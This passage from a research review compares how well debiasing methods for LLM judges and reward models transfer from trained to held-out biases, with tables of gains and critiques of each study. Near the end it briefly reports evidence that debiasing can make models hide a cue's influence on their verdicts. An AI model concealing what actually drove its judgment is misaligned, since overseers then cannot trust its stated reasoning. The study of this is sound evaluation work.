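| Verbosity | Yes | +3.8 | +2.2 | +13.0 |
| Bandwagon | Yes | +1.0 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
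| Sentiment | Yes | +1.2 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| Position | Yes | −5.4 | −3.8 | −23.3 |
| Authority | No | +2.4 | +6.4 | +10.8 |
| Confidence | No | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Formatting | No | −2.6 | −1.2 | −2.6 |

The paper concludes that the detector doesn't transfer reliably, because performance fell in five of the nine new combinations. This is true, but the worst results by far are for position, which the detector had trained on. Some critiques may have changed the verdict in one answer order but not the other, which would make the judge less consistent. Authority was new to the detector, yet results on it improved for all three judges, and the average gain was larger than for bandwagon or sentiment.

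Much of the difference among the new biases could come from how much room the judges had to improve. Without the detector, they were right on 51% to 79% of the authority examples, but on 91% to 99% of the confidence and formatting examples. Claude could have gained at most 1 point on confidence. The losses on confidence are also small, and 1 point is five examples out of 500. The losses on formatting are more convincing because all three judges got worse, though no single drop is clearly larger than chance.

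When the prompt warned the judges about authority cues, their accuracy on those examples rose by 11.8, 11.6 and 23.8 points, about two and a half times the detector's average gain. This suggests that the detector left much of the authority bias in place. However, the warning names the bias, so the comparison only indicates what is possible once a developer knows about it.

### Methods that name no bias

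One comparison in the same study comes close to measuring retention. Each judge also critiqued its own verdict instead of using the detector. In the main version, the prompt for the critique names the bias being tested. In another version, used only with Claude Opus 4.6, the prompt asks whether "any systematic bias" affected the verdict, without naming one. The table shows the gain from each version over the judge's first verdict.

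| Bias | Critique that names the bias | Critique that names none |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Position | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Bandwagon | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Sentiment | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Authority | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Confidence | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Formatting | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Mean | 3.1 | 1.8 |

Both columns use the same judge, questions and basic procedure, so dividing the second mean by the first gives a fair analogue of retention, which is 56%. But nearly all of the gain without naming the bias comes from position and sentiment, and the ratio across the other five biases is only 21%. The paper describes the general critique as nearly as effective as the specific one, which seems overstated for verbosity and authority, two of the three biases where naming the bias helped most.

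Small differences in this table mean little, because the paper gives three figures, from 91.2% to 92.6%, for Claude's consistency on position after what appears to be the same named critique. More importantly, nobody trained the judge here, so the open-ended question may only prompt Claude to recall text about these well-known biases from its training data.

The equivalent methods for reward models are Crome, by Srivastava and colleagues, and CausalRM, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. CausalRM was tested on length and sycophancy. Neither method has a version in which the bias is specified, so the only in-family figures for comparison come from rival methods and are rough.

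SteerRM's single test beyond formatting is weaker evidence. It is useful to know that the procedure also works when applied to a second bias, but the test doesn't show that correcting formatting reduces any other bias.

### Comparing the studies

The table lists the results that have both an in-family and a held-out figure. Gains are in percentage points, measured against a control where the study had one. The scales differ between rows, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

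| Study | Developed on | Tested on | In-family gain | Held-out gain | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues | Suggested answer | Eight other biases | 13 | 11 | The trained bias started much weaker |
| Imran and colleagues, BCT | Argument for a wrong answer | Five other biases | Clear on both models | Clear on one model, none on the other | Tuning probably used some of the test biases |
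| Wang and colleagues | Majority claim | Expert claim, irrelevant information | −1.5 to 9.9 | −4.9 to 31.7 | A doubtful baseline |
| Zhou and colleagues, reward model | OffsetBias, or the tested types | Nine bias types | 18.9 | 3.7 | Overlapping types and differently built pairs |
| Zhou and colleagues, AI judge | OffsetBias, or the tested types | Twelve bias types | 9.9 | 0.2 | Different training procedures |
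| *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, detector | Verbosity, bandwagon, sentiment, position | Authority, confidence, formatting | 3.6 without position | 1.2 | Little room to improve on two new biases |
| *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, self-critique | No training | Seven biases | 3.1 | 1.8 | One judge that already knows the biases |

Held-out gains are usually positive on average but smaller than in-family gains. This pattern appears with consistency training, preference data, a detector and self-critique, so it is unlikely to be specific to one method. Wang and colleagues' results are an exception, but they are too erratic to be strong evidence for or against the pattern. In Chua and colleagues' study, the two gains were similar in absolute terms, but the proportional reduction was little more than a third as large on held-out biases as on the trained bias.

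In almost every study that reports results for individual biases, at least one bias got worse or failed to improve, which the average doesn't show. This can happen even with biases that seem related to the training data. Post hoc, for example, got worse for GPT OSS, although it pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, as the training bias did. A developer who sees a positive mean should therefore still expect some biases to get worse.

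Debiasing transfers poorly to position bias. Training on suggested answers didn't reduce it, training on majority claims lowered accuracy on new subjects when the right answer came second, and the detector made judges less consistent even after it was trained on position bias. All three results fit the explanation that position bias gives a judge no text to ignore, but the unnamed self-critique improved Claude's consistency by 5.8 points. Asking a judge to reconsider may work differently from training it to disregard something.

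Other findings each rest on a single study. Only Chua and colleagues tested whether varied wording improves transfer, and only Imran and colleagues reported evidence that debiasing makes models hide a cue's influence on held-out biases. The estimate that a reward model keeps about 20% of the in-family gain depends on Zhou and colleagues' comparison with OffsetBias, which they ran as a baseline, not as a test of transfer. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and a single proper fold on the same reward model would be better evidence.
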